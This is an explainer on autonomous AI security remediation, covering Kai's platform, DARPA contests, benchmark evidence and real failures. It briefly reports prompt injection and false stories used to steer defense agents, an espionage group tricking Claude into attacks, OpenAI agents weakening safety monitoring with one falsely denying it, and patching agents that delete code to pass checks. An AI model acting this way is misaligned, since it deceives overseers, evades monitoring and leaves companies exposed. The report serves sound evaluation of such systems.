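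Automatic repair developed more slowly. In *The Road to Autonomous Cloud Security Remediation*, Schwartz (2023) writes that when companies ran one or two applications in their own data centers, an engineer could log in to a server and fix a flaw, but in practice nobody did. Schwartz co-founded Dazz, which sold remediation software.

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, tested automatic repair in its Cyber Grand Challenge. In the final, in August 2016, seven computer systems competed with no human help. Each had to find flaws in programs it had never seen, patch its own copies, and prove that it could exploit its rivals' copies. The systems ran the programs on many altered inputs and calculated which inputs would crash them. Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure, won. DARPA deducted points when a patch slowed or broke a program, so a system could lose by making too many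 patches. The programs were written for the contest and ran on a greatly simplified operating system, which made the task far easier than repairing a company's real software.

Language models brought this kind of work to ordinary software. By 2025, systems from a later DARPA contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, were finding and patching flaws in open-source projects. Lbath and colleagues conclude that by October 2025 agents had found, confirmed and patched flaws in real software without human intervention.

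The new abilities of a model that matter most to a company's security team are reading text written for people, such as a software maker's warning or an old support ticket, and choosing a next step when no playbook fits. But a model can give different answers to the same question and make mistakes that nobody foresaw. Most designs therefore use fixed rules for exact, repetitive work and a model for cases the rules don't cover.

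### From thousands of findings to a short list

Suppose a company has 5,000 container images. A container image is a package that holds a program and the libraries (ready-made pieces of code) it needs. The company can start any number of identical copies of an image, called containers. On Monday, the maker of a library that unpacks compressed files announces a flaw in it and releases a corrected version. The flaw lets an attacker run commands inside a container by getting its program to unpack a specially made file. The library is in 3,000 of the company's images.

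**Collecting.** The system gathers findings from the scanners and a list of what the company owns. Fixed rules do most of this work by requesting the data, rejecting incomplete records, and converting the rest to one format. Kai's platform also draws on logs and threat news feeds. In November 2026, Kai extended the platform to the external attack surface, the systems a company exposes to the internet (Kai, 2026).

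In Kai's published design, deterministic algorithms, which always give the same output for the same input, clean and validate the data before it reaches a model. They also split the data into pieces, because a model can process only a limited amount at once. While Tenable was developing its agent, Hexa AI, a query covering more than 5,000 machines and other assets exceeded that limit and failed.

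Claude then handles the cases the rules can't resolve, which Anthropic describes as analyzing inconsistent findings and extracting information from unstructured data. For example, two scanners might report different versions of the library in the same image, or the only record of who owns a program might be a sentence in a two-year-old ticket. Kai uses two classes of Claude model, Sonnet and Opus, depending on the task.

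**Removing duplicates.** Two scanners have each reported the library in all 3,000 images, which makes 6,000 findings. A rule can merge any two that share an image identifier and a flaw number, leaving 3,000. Kai does this with fixed algorithms before using the model. Its competitor Brinqa appears to use AI agents. In Help Net Security's *Brinqa targets manual bottlenecks in exposure management with integrated AI agents*, Brinqa's chief executive lists deduplication among the agents' features. A rule works better for container images because their identifiers are exact. A model is more useful for a laptop that appears under three names in three systems, though a wrong merge there could hide a machine that still has the flaw.

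**Checking whether an attacker can use the flaw.** Rules can establish that only 1,200 of the 3,000 images are in use and the rest are old versions in storage. Software that traces calls between programs finds that only 300 of the 1,200 ever use the faulty part of the library. The network settings and the programs' code show that 60 of those 300 accept files from outside the company. A model can help by reading the maker's announcement and working out which conditions to check, such as a setting that must be switched on for the attack to work.

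Kai considers whether a flaw can be reached over the network, whether an attacker could combine it with others, and how exploitable it is in practice. Anthropic doesn't say which of these judgments come from Claude and which from fixed rules. Some other systems try the attack. The Defense Factory, which grew out of a security drive at OpenAI, merges duplicates and then tests whether a flaw is exploitable, according to OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing*.

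**Ranking.** The 60 images come first, then the 240 that handle only internal files. The other 900 in use can wait for their next routine update, and the company can block the 1,800 stored ones from starting again. Fixed rules are enough to produce this order, as they are for the four questions in CISA's directive. A model could add information from documents, such as a note that one of the 60 handles medical records.

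### From a plan to a working fix

**Planning.** The company fixes a container image by building a new one with the corrected library and replacing the running copies of the old one. Many images are built on a shared base image, so the system looks for the fewest changes that will fix all 60. Here, the company has to update the library in four base images and then rebuild the 60 images on top of them.

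Rules are enough to find a version number, but a model is useful when the new version behaves differently and someone has to adapt the program's code. Kai aims for the least invasive fix and checks both what the new version needs and what depends on it. It then sends the plan to the person responsible for the program.

At this step, Kai's Auto Remediation feature determines whether the platform can fix a confirmed finding itself or has to stage the change for a technician. Neither SecurityInfoWatch nor Anthropic gives the criteria. A sensible rule might allow an automatic fix if the new version is a minor update, good tests exist, and the program doesn't handle payments. If 55 of the 60 images qualified but the other five contained code that works only with the old version of the library, those five would go to a technician.

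Bolzoni says in Anthropic's customer story that Kai runs language models as "a fully autonomous system rather than as a chatbot". This suggests that nobody has to type a request for each analysis, but a person may still approve the result. For flaws in a company's own applications, Kai gives engineers "commit-ready" fixes, which are finished changes they can add to the code. That part of the product seems to need a person's approval.

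**Blocking the attack in the meantime.** A temporary block can protect the 60 programs until new images are built and tested. In July, Tenzai (2026), which sells automated attack testing, announced software that writes rules for a web application firewall, which inspects requests before they reach a program. The software tests each rule against the attack and against attempts to get around the rule. It then helps to install the rule in audit mode, where the firewall records what it would have blocked but lets everything through. Although Tenzai advertises this as autonomous mitigation, the customer's team decides whether to switch on blocking after seeing how many legitimate requests the rule would have stopped.

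OpenAI and Cisco released another such tool, Shirudo, in November. It uses AI-generated "shields" to stop exploits on Linux machines without taking a service offline, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Cisco Unveil AI-Assisted Linux Security Tool to Block Exploits* (2026). The shields use eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the core of the operating system.

**Testing.** A patch can pass a program's ordinary tests without removing the flaw. Lbath and colleagues cite earlier research in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes didn't fully remove the vulnerability. They therefore treat writing a patch and judging it as separate tasks, since a good judge has to reject a wrong patch even when it passes the tests.

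*Bulkhead* (2026) separates writing a patch from checking it. It is a research system for patching flaws that let an attacker break out of a container into the machine that runs it. Before a model writes anything, the system records the attack to prevent, the required security property, and the normal behavior to preserve. The model then proposes a patch, and a separate program applies it, builds the software, and runs a mathematical check of the security property. Where possible, the program also repeats the original attack and a set of ordinary tasks. Because the requirements are fixed in advance, the model can't make a bad patch pass by changing them.

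In the invented case, the system runs each program's tests on the rebuilt images and replays the attack against them. Three of the 55 fail because the new library rejects an old file format. The system sends those three to an engineer with the results, leaving 52.

**Deploying.** Fixed rules usually handle the release. A common method is to send 5% of a program's traffic to the new version, watch for errors for half an hour, and then move the rest. A model is needed only if something unexpected happens. Anthropic's account of Kai doesn't describe how fixes reach running machines.

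Tenable describes its own process in more detail, with the example of a security employee who types "patch it" about a Chrome browser flaw on a group of Macs. Several agents, each with a narrow job, find the affected machines, match them to devices the company manages, identify the version that fixes the flaw, and find the update package. The main agent then stops and writes a proposal that lists the devices, the change, the time window and the likely disruption. If the employee approves, the system creates a group of only those devices, triggers the update, and schedules a new scan.

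Tenable and Kai both call their fixed software a "harness". Kai describes its harness as preparing data for the model. Tenable describes one that also controls what the model may do with its conclusions, by checking every request an agent makes against the permissions of the employee who gave the order and requiring fuller approval for changes that affect more machines. Kai may have similar controls, and it mentions auditability, but its public account focuses on the quality of the analysis. A CISO worried about automated fixes would learn more from Tenable's account.

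After installing a fix, the system has to verify that the flaw is gone. An old copy may still be running even though the new image is in storage, so the system has to scan the running containers and, if possible, repeat the attack. Rules can do most of this, with a model to interpret unclear results. Kai says that verification is part of its pipeline, and OpenAI has the Defense Factory retest fixes independently after deployment. Many companies still rely on people for this step, as most of Kai's respondents said.

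**Rolling back.** One of the 52 programs starts failing under heavy traffic. A rule detects the rise in errors and restarts the previous image, which takes minutes because the company kept it. But that image still has the flaw, so the temporary block must stay on while an engineer looks for the cause. Containers are easy to roll back, but if a new version has already changed records in a database, bringing back the old program doesn't restore them. Tenable's proposals include a warning to the employee that the action won't be reversed automatically.

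### Where a person could be asked

The company could put a person at several points in this process, and the amount of work varies a great deal between them.

| What a person could do | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Investigate every affected image | 3,000 |
| Check a sample of the images judged less urgent | Perhaps 50 |
| Switch on the temporary block | 1 |
| Approve the changes to the base images | 4 |
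| Approve each release | 52 |
| Repair what the system couldn't | 8 |
| Decide what to do after the failed release | 1 |

At Bolzoni's estimate of 10 to 20 investigations a day, checking all 3,000 images by hand would take 150 to 300 working days. Approving changes to four base images might take an hour, so the company could have a person approve the final changes and still keep nearly all the time saved by automating the investigation. The numbers are invented, and a company whose teams share no base images would have many more changes to approve. The company would also have other flaws to deal with that week.

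Approval at the end has a different weakness because it covers only the fixes the system proposes. If the system wrongly decides that a program never uses the faulty code, nobody receives an approval request. Anthropic acknowledges that a single model error at Kai's scale can pass through the pipeline and leave a real vulnerability unfixed. A CISO with limited staff might do better to have them check some of the 2,940 images judged less urgent instead of approving all 52 releases.

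Companies that have described their own systems mostly have people review the agents' work at the end. In OpenAI's collection of examples from February to August 2026, agents at the financial company Ramp find, confirm and patch flaws, and people review the changes. Cloudflare's agents search 128 code repositories and produce patches for review. *Astelia launches agentic AI to cut vulnerability noise* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Astelia, which sells software for checking whether attackers can reach new flaws, keeps human approval at "key decision points".

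### Containing an intruder

Fixing a flaw keeps attackers from getting in through it, but doesn't stop one who is already inside. Containment limits what that attacker can do, usually by cutting a machine off from the network or suspending a stolen account, while leaving the flaw in place.

Microsoft's security software, Defender, has a feature called automatic attack disruption that does this. When it detects an attack run by a person, it immediately contains the affected device and the user accounts on it, then opens an incident where the security team can see what it did, according to Microsoft. On the scale above, it reports afterwards. The detection relies on AI models and on the work of Microsoft's security researchers, and the software compares signals from several sources before it acts. The actions themselves are a short, fixed list:

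- "Device contain" blocks communication with a suspicious device. The company's other computers enforce the block by refusing to talk to it, as trackr.live's *Defender’s Auto-Isolate Preview* explains.
- "Isolate device", an automatic action that Microsoft introduced as a preview in May 2026, enforces the block on the suspicious machine itself. Staff can still investigate, because the machine stays connected to Microsoft's security services, according to VPN Central's *Microsoft Defender can now automatically isolate compromised devices during active attacks*.
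- "Disable user" suspends a compromised account.

Suspending accounts matters because attackers often work from a machine that the company's software doesn't control. In one ransomware case Microsoft describes, attackers on a device without Defender used a stolen account to try to encrypt other computers over the network. Defender had already contained the account, so the computers running Defender refused the commands. The attackers tried again later that day with other stolen accounts, and Defender contained those too.

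The first encryption attempt came about half an hour after the attack began. A system that waited for approval would have needed it within that time, at whatever hour the attackers chose. When a patch takes a week, there is usually half an hour for someone to read a proposal. Containment is also easier to undo than a patch. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains that an administrator can release a device or enable an account from the incident page. This doesn't recover the business lost in the meantime, but it doesn't require rebuilding any software.

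The case for acting without approval is therefore stronger for containment than for most fixes. Kai's platform does both. SiliconANGLE reported in March that when the platform's agents detect suspicious activity, they can isolate machines, revoke credentials (such as passwords and access keys) or start closer monitoring, using the security products a customer already has. But Kai's survey asked about automated remediation, and a CISO who wouldn't let software patch a booking system without approval might still let it suspend a stolen account.

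A company needs both to install the corrected library and to isolate any program an attacker has entered. If an attacker had used the library flaw to enter one of the 60 programs on Monday night, installing the corrected library on Tuesday would have left the intruder inside, with any passwords taken from the container. Isolating the program would have stopped the intruder, but the same file would have let the attacker back in if an administrator had released the program with the old library still in place.

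## How well do autonomous defense systems perform?

Kai's main performance figures are in Anthropic's customer story. In one case, Kai's platform sorted 250 million findings in 20 hours and dismissed 83% of them as harmless. In another, it sorted 2.5 million findings from one large company's 5,000 container images in under an hour and dismissed 99.5%. Both Kai and Anthropic benefit from good results, and the story mentions no outside check.

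### Checking Kai's figures

Sorting 250 million findings in 20 hours works out to about 3,500 a second, so a language model is unlikely to have read each one. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how long models took to judge alarms from a code scanner at Tencent. Average times ranged from 2.1 to 109.5 seconds per alarm, and costs from $0.0011 to $0.12. Even at 2.1 seconds per finding, Kai would have needed to run about 7,300 requests at once for 20 hours. At the study's costs per alarm, judging all 250 million findings would have cost between $275,000 and $30 million.

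More likely, rules settled most of the findings, or grouped identical ones so that a model judged each group once. This approach is sensible and fits Kai's published design. But the 20 hours would then mostly measure how fast the rules run, and one wrong judgment about a group would dismiss every finding in it.

The first job left 42.5 million findings, and the second left 12,500. Kai estimates that an analyst can investigate 10 to 20 findings a day. At that rate, three to six analysts could investigate the second job's findings in a year, but the first job's would take one analyst at least two million working days. Anthropic writes that Kai triggered automatic remediation for the exploitable findings, but it doesn't say how many were exploitable or how many of the fixes worked.

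According to the customer story, the second job also saved roughly 3 million hours a year. Analysts who complete 10 to 20 investigations per eight-hour day would need only 1 to 2 million hours for 2.5 million findings, though the higher figure could still be right if new scans keep producing findings throughout the year. The calculation also assumes that analysts would otherwise have investigated every finding separately. Hardly any company would have hired the about 1,500 people needed to work 3 million hours in a year. The customer instead gained answers about findings that nobody would have looked at, which are useful only if they are correct.

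The most important missing number is how many real flaws Kai dismissed. If one in every thousand of the 2,487,500 dismissed findings was real, 99.9% of Kai's dismissals would have been correct, but it would still have missed about 2,500 real flaws. Even if all 12,500 findings it kept were real, those missed flaws would be about a sixth of all the real ones.

Anthropic also describes the 99.5% figure in two ways. In one version, Kai dismissed 99.5% of the 2.5 million findings as false positives, which would leave 12,500. In the other, it eliminated 99.5% of the false positives, which could leave many more. If 100,000 of the findings were real, for example, about 112,000 would remain. Neither version gives the number of real flaws among the dismissed findings.

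Kai could estimate that number by having people check a large random sample of the dismissed findings. Even if 3,000 checks found no real flaws, the true rate could be as high as one in a thousand, at 95% confidence. The checks would take one analyst 150 to 300 working days, far less than the millions of hours that Kai's platform supposedly saves.

### How often AI dismisses a real flaw

Other researchers have measured this error on much smaller sets of findings. Du and colleagues used 433 alarms that Tencent's staff had checked by hand, of which 328 were false and 105 were real bugs. The best method combined a language model with conventional program analysis. It removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms, depending on the model, but dismissed 12% to 25% of the real bugs. Simply asking a model worked much worse. Claude Opus 4 removed only 26% of the false alarms that way and dismissed 17% of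 the real bugs.

If Kai's platform missed real flaws at the same rate as Tencent's best method, and all 12,500 findings it kept were real, it would have dismissed between 1,700 and 4,200 real flaws. One in a thousand is therefore not an extreme assumption. The estimate of dismissed flaws would be lower if many of the 12,500 were false positives, and newer models may make fewer mistakes than those Du and colleagues tested.

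*Sifting the Noise* (2026) reports a similar error rate on the OWASP Benchmark, a public set of test programs. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly dismissed 314 of 1,411 real flaws, or 22%. It missed only about 1% of the flaws that let an attacker slip commands into a database query. It did far worse on weaknesses that don't appear as a clear path from an attacker's input to a dangerous operation, sometimes because it assumed protections that weren't there. A company could reasonably let such an agent dismiss database findings by itself and have people review the harder types. An overall figure like Kai's 99.5% doesn't show which types an agent can handle alone.

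The findings in Kai's second job came from software composition analysis, in which a scanner lists the libraries in a program and looks up their known flaws by name and version number. Such a scanner ignores how the program uses each library, so a very high share of false positives is believable. *SCARVA* (2026), a study of how to investigate such findings, cites a tool that traces whether the program could reach the faulty function. The tool removed 94% of the false positives from npm audit, a common scanner for JavaScript libraries.

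*VEX-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can tell if an attacker could exploit such a flaw in practice, which makes it the closest test here to what Kai did for its customer. It uses 75 expert-labeled cases. Even if all 75 were exploitable and an agent got every one right, its true miss rate could be as high as 4%. Confirming a miss rate of one in a thousand would require a much larger test.

### Analysts with and without AI

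The evidence is better for sorting alerts, which are signs of a possible attack. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a trial of a Microsoft agent that sorts suspicious emails reported by employees. Bono, who works at Microsoft, randomly assigned 167 professional security analysts to three groups. One group worked without AI, one saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and one got emails in the agent's order without knowing that AI was involved. Each analyst judged 25 real emails.

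Analysts using the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of work. That figure assumes a perfect agent, because it happened to make no mistakes on the study's 93 emails. In Microsoft's larger internal samples, the agent caught about 80% of malicious emails, and about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts were right. At that accuracy, analysts would find five times as many malicious emails per minute, or three times as many if 20% of the emails were malicious instead of 12%.

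Around four-fifths of the gain came from no longer showing analysts the emails that the agent had judged harmless. This saves time, but if the agent catches 80% of malicious emails, analysts never see the other 20%. At that accuracy, the agent and analysts together caught 70% of the malicious emails, while analysts working alone caught 79%. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and Bono concludes that the agent doesn't reduce protection. But the trial was too small to rule out a drop of several percentage points.

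Bono also falsely labeled some malicious emails "harmless" to see whether analysts would notice. Analysts who saw the false label missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts without AI. Bono takes this as a reason not to have people review such emails at all, since they tend to agree with the agent, but it is at least as good a reason to hide the agent's verdict from them. A company that checks a sample of its dismissed findings should also hide the verdicts from its checkers, who may otherwise repeat the AI's mistakes.

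*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on a harder task, investigating possible break-ins to cloud systems. The researchers work for Amazon Web Services and were testing their own agent. They built simulated customer systems, replayed attacks based on 129 patterns from real incidents, and added harmless activity that looked suspicious. The agent missed 14 of 475 attacks (3%) and correctly rejected 73% of 319 false alarms, although the paper's breakdown by attack type works out at 69%.

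Human analysts typically catch 85% to 90% of attacks and reject 70% to 80% of false alarms, according to Begimher and colleagues. The agent may be better at noticing attacks, but this comparison can't establish that because the human figures come from everyday work under time pressure, not from the same 794 cases.

Sixty percent of the cases were attacks, but the share is much lower in many real alert queues. In Bono's sample of reported emails, 12% were malicious. At that rate, an agent with the same error rates as Amazon's would raise two false alarms for every attack it caught. If only 1% of alerts were attacks, it would raise 27 false alarms per attack caught. Analysts would still benefit because they would have far fewer alerts to read, but a system that cut off a machine after every alarm would mostly cut off healthy machines.

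Amazon's agent also found only 42% of the evidence it should have discovered beyond the alert. It could correctly conclude that an attack was real without identifying the other accounts the intruder had taken, which a system must do to contain the intruder.

Records from working security teams are more realistic but harder to interpret. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant in a security operations center, the team that watches a company's systems for attacks. The analysts chose which alerts to bring to the assistant, and its reasoning influenced their conclusions, so their agreement with it is poor evidence of its accuracy.

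### The AI Cyber Challenge

In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, whose results came out in August 2025, seven teams' systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on real open-source programs in which the organizers had planted 63 flaws. Together they found 54 and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Those rates, 86% and 68%, were up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch.

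DARPA also gives an average cost of about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful submission as a task, including proof that a flaw exists or a correct judgment of another tool's report, so $152 is not the average cost of fixing a flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and language models, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw they patched. That overstates the cost per flaw for a single system, because seven teams were doing the same work and they also found real flaws that nobody had planted.

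The combined results look better than those of any one system. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, analyzed the contest's database and the teams' code. Some of them work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, so they aren't neutral. They found that reliability explained most of the difference in scores. The second- and third-place systems stopped making progress partway through, probably because the network analyzer Wireshark needed about a terabyte of disk space. An engineer could have dealt with a full disk in minutes, but the rules allowed no human help. Another system lost most of its patch points to a bug in how it submitted patches.

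The contest also included a small triage test. The organizers sent out 13 reports of possible flaws, 8 correct and 5 wrong. Two systems that relied mainly on a language model's judgment classified 10 and 9 of the reports correctly, far below the accuracy Kai would need to dismiss millions of findings safely.

The results on real flaws are encouraging. By Zhang and colleagues' count, the systems found 25 flaws that the organizers hadn't planted, and the systems patched 12 of them. Cybersecurity Dive reports that DARPA then paid the finalists to look for flaws in important open-source software, and that they had found 83 by March 2026.

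### Do AI-written patches work?

An automatic check of a patch usually builds the program, repeats the known attack, and runs the existing tests. A bad patch can pass all three steps. Zhang and colleagues gave the contest's flaws to Claude Code and to a simpler patching agent, then had experts read the patches that passed. The experts judged 38% of Claude Code's patches and 46% of the simpler agent's to be wrong. The two highest-scoring contest systems did better, with 16% and 21% of their patches wrong.

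*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes how a bad patch can appear to work. In the programming language PHP, a function that makes lists of numbers crashed when given a certain mix of inputs. One possible patch makes the function return an error if either input isn't text. This stops the crash, and PHP's old tests still pass. But the function is supposed to accept some mixtures, such as the number 9.9 and the text "0", so the patch would break websites that rely on them.

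Le and colleagues tested patches for 112 real bugs by running the tests that each program's developers had written for their own fix. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 213 flaws and compared each patched program with a correctly repaired one on harmful and harmless inputs. The table gives results for several models, and each study used the same agent software for all the models it tested.

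| Study | Model | Stopped the known crash | Passed the stricter check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 78% | 44% |
| Le and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85% | 48% |
| Le and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 61% |
| Shen and colleagues | GPT-5 | 96% | 42% |
| Shen and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 58% |

Newer models are clearly better, but even the best ones stopped the crash much more often than they repaired the program. Spending more didn't close this gap. When Shen and colleagues raised the limit for OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, from $5 to $25 per flaw, its success rate rose only from 59% to 62%.

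The most common failure was adding a check near where the program crashed without fixing the cause. This accounted for 41 of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the crash but failed the stricter checks. Another agent prevented a crash in a network analysis library by deleting the block of code that extracted information about encrypted connections.

Both studies may understate how well the agents would perform in ordinary use. Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose cause is not where the program crashes, and a secure patch can fail a developer's test because it handles an unusual input differently. Easier benchmarks, however, can overstate performance. On an older set of public flaws, about a quarter of the agents' patches closely matched the developers' published fixes, which suggests that the models reproduced fixes from their training data.

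Existing tests catch few bad patches, which is the more worrying result for a company. In Le and colleagues' study, 95% of Opus 4.7's patches passed the programs' existing tests, but only 61% passed the developers' new ones. A system that installed every patch that stopped the attack and passed the existing tests would install many bad ones. The patches could still save an engineer hours as first drafts, if the engineer understands the program well enough to spot a deleted feature.

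These benchmarks apply to only part of what Kai does. They are more relevant to the finished code changes Kai offers for flaws in customers' own applications than to library updates, which usually take little new code.

### Do companies that automate lose less in a breach?

CISOs care less about benchmark scores than about whether automation reduces the damage from attacks. People who claim that it does often cite IBM's yearly reports on the cost of data breaches, because they compare breached companies that use a lot of AI and automation in security with those that use little. This comparison shows only a correlation, so it can't show what would happen if a particular company bought an automated security system.

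Suppose half of all breached companies have strong security teams and half have weak ones. A breach costs $3 million with a strong team and $5 million with a weak one, whether or not the company uses automation. If 80% of the strong teams and 20% of the weak ones use automation, the average breach costs $3.4 million at companies with automation and $4.6 million at those without it. A vendor could advertise the $1.2 million difference as savings from its product, even though the difference comes entirely from the strength of the teams.

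Companies that automate may well differ in this way. They are likely to have more money, newer systems and a better list of what they own, all of which make a breach cheaper to handle. The bias can also make automation look less effective than it is. If automation stops the small breaches completely, only the serious ones are counted, and the average cost at companies that automate could rise even though they are safer.

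### Acting alone on live systems

None of the tests described here let an AI system make changes to a running business's computers. The contest systems patched copies of programs, Amazon's agent investigated attacks without trying to stop them, and Microsoft's analysts worked on saved emails. Researchers can measure how quickly an agent reacts by letting it block attackers in a simulated network. But the simulation will reflect the harm from wrongly blocking a server only if its designers know what depends on that server, and many companies don't know this about their own networks.

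Autonomous defense systems have stopped some live attacks. Microsoft's software, for example, contained a ransomware attack, but Microsoft chose which case to publish. A CISO would also need to know how often the software suspended accounts that had not been compromised.

The evidence supports using AI to sort findings and alerts and to draft patches, provided people check samples of what it dismisses and review the code it writes. There is much less evidence for letting it act alone on live systems. A large company could help fill this gap with a randomized trial. It could let the system act immediately in half of its offices and require approval in the rest, then compare how far intruders got and how many hours of work each group lost to mistaken actions.

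## What can go wrong when a defense system acts without approval?

Many other security leaders share the distrust of automated decisions that some CISOs expressed in Kai's survey. In May and June 2026, hundreds of security leaders attended three closed meetings, summarized in Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Through the CISO Lens* (2026). They generally agreed that people should review some decisions, especially changes to running systems, but did not agree on exactly which ones. Some were already building systems that find, confirm and fix the most urgent flaws within hours.

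Most of the documented failures involve ordinary automation or people in a hurry. An AI agent that changes live systems could fail in the same ways and in a few new ones.

### A correct diagnosis with a harmful fix

In December 2025, Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, was changing its firewall to protect customers from a critical flaw in React, a popular tool for building web pages (Cloudflare, 2025). The firewall had to inspect a larger part of each incoming request, and Cloudflare released that change gradually. Engineers then noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. Customers didn't depend on the tool, so the engineers switched it off using a system that sends changes to every server within seconds.

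Switching off the tool triggered a programming error that had gone unnoticed for years. Websites that accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors for 25 minutes, until the engineers reversed the change. Cloudflare was right about the flaw and to act on it, but the harm came from a side change that seemed too minor to need care.

The best-known case of a fast automatic update going wrong is the CrowdStrike outage of July 19, 2024, though no AI agent caused it. CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches customers' computers for attacks, and the company sends it new detection rules whenever attackers change their methods. Engineers wrote these rules, which were separate from the product's AI, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

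One type of rule could check 21 pieces of information about activity on a computer, but Falcon supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because the tests and earlier rules accepted any value for the 21st, so Falcon never read it. A rule sent out on July 19 required a particular value, so Falcon tried to read a 21st item that didn't exist. Because Falcon ran inside the kernel, the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer.

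The update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, as Doan and Day reported in *The worst IT catastrophe ever* (2024). Geller estimates the damage in the billions of dollars.

CrowdStrike corrected the mismatch and made Falcon check how many items it has before reading one. CrowdStrike now sends new rules to a small group of machines first and then to larger groups, with time in between to look for problems. Customers can choose when and where to receive them. According to Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), security companies in its partner program must release updates gradually and monitor the results too. Microsoft also began testing a way for security products to run outside the kernel, where a crash does less damage.

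A series of American outages in mid-November 2026 may be a more recent example. Within about a week, outages hit Microsoft's email service, several large banks and an internal system at the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Federal Aviation Administration halted flights nationwide. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked the NSA and bank outages to botched patches for flaws that AI had found, according to *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026). Microsoft fixed about 1,400 flaws in October, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports experts' warnings that rushed patches can fail because they change core systems.

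The evidence that patches caused these outages is mixed. Stanciuc traces the claim about the banks and the NSA to three unnamed people who spoke to The Washington Sun. Crosscheck's fact-check, *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026), finds that explanations from the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA contradict the claim. Walker's *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (2026) reports that Chase blamed an internal software bug and the FAA blamed a flood of network traffic that destabilized old equipment. Walker adds that the previous 30 days had only three major outages, compared with a typical five.

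By November 24, US officials were blaming the outages on the push to fix vulnerabilities (ABC News, *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*, 2026). Rushed patches probably caused some of the outages, but it isn't clear which. None of these accounts identifies an AI system that installed a patch without approval.

### False alarms that lock people out

In April 2025, staff at many organizations lost access to their accounts in Entra ID, Microsoft's login service. Alerts warned that their passwords had leaked, although some of the locked accounts had unique passwords, according to TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts*. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* attributes the lockouts to a new feature that revokes passwords suspected of having leaked.

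Microsoft gave a different cause, according to SOCRadar. The company had meant to log only information about users' login tokens, the temporary codes that keep people signed in, but it logged the tokens themselves. This led it to invalidate the tokens by accident, which set off alerts and locked out a small percentage of users over five hours. If Microsoft is right, better detection wouldn't have helped, because the information behind the alerts was wrong. A person asked to approve each lockout might have approved the first few, but would probably have become suspicious after fifty.

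The effects of a mistaken lockout can last long after the lockout is reversed. According to *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), Google Cloud wrongly suspended the account of Railway, a company that runs software for other businesses, on May 19, 2026. Google restored access within seven minutes of Railway's emergency request, but the outage lasted about eight hours (webhosting.today, 2026). Programs that Railway ran on other companies' machines kept working, but customers couldn't reach them because the stored directions for sending traffic to them had expired.

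Google suspended Railway's account in an automated action that also affected other accounts. Google hadn't publicly explained the action when InfoQ (2026) covered the outage, so it may not have been a security measure. A mistaken security lockout would have had the same effect on Railway. At least one of Railway's customers moved to another provider the next day.

### Attackers who turn a defense against its owner

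An attacker can also set off a false alarm on purpose so that the defense itself does damage. Suppose a company's system locks any account after five failed logins. An attacker with a list of 2,000 employees' usernames can lock out all of them by entering 10,000 wrong passwords, without ever getting into an account. At five attempts a second, that takes about 33 minutes.

Attackers can also exploit a system that blocks suspicious internet addresses if they can make hostile traffic appear to come from a supplier. The company's own firewall then cuts off the supplier. This becomes easier the better attackers understand what triggers a response, and vendors describe their products' responses in public documentation.

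Language models add another weakness because they act on what text means. A defense agent reads log entries, file names, emails and support tickets, and outsiders can write some of that text. An attacker might include a false explanation for suspicious activity, or words that the agent mistakes for an instruction from its owner (prompt injection). A false story worked in Anthropic's 2025 case, where the espionage group got Claude to attack companies by claiming to be testing their defenses.

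There is much less public evidence of attackers manipulating autonomous defenses than of bad updates, so nobody can say how common such manipulation is. Human approval only partly protects against it, because an agent that relies on false information will probably repeat it in its summary for the approver.

### Agents with too much access

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so.

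A defense agent needs some power to change systems, and the easiest way to provide it is to give the agent an administrator's account. In the hotel example, the agent has to update one file-sharing program, but an administrator's account would also let it change the booking system. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that companies' methods for granting access were designed for human users and don't fit agents that work at great scale and can start other agents. Participants at its meetings considered the first requirement to be an inventory of which agents exist, who created them, what they can reach, and what they may do.

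### When is approval worth the wait?

These failures don't mean that a person should approve everything, because waiting has its own risks. A company should let the system act when the expected loss from waiting exceeds the extra expected loss from an unreviewed mistake:

*p* × *B* > (*u* − *r*) × *C*

Here *p* is the chance of a breach while the fix awaits review, and *B* is the cost of the breach. The chance that the fix causes an outage is *u* without review and *r* with it, and *C* is the cost of the outage.

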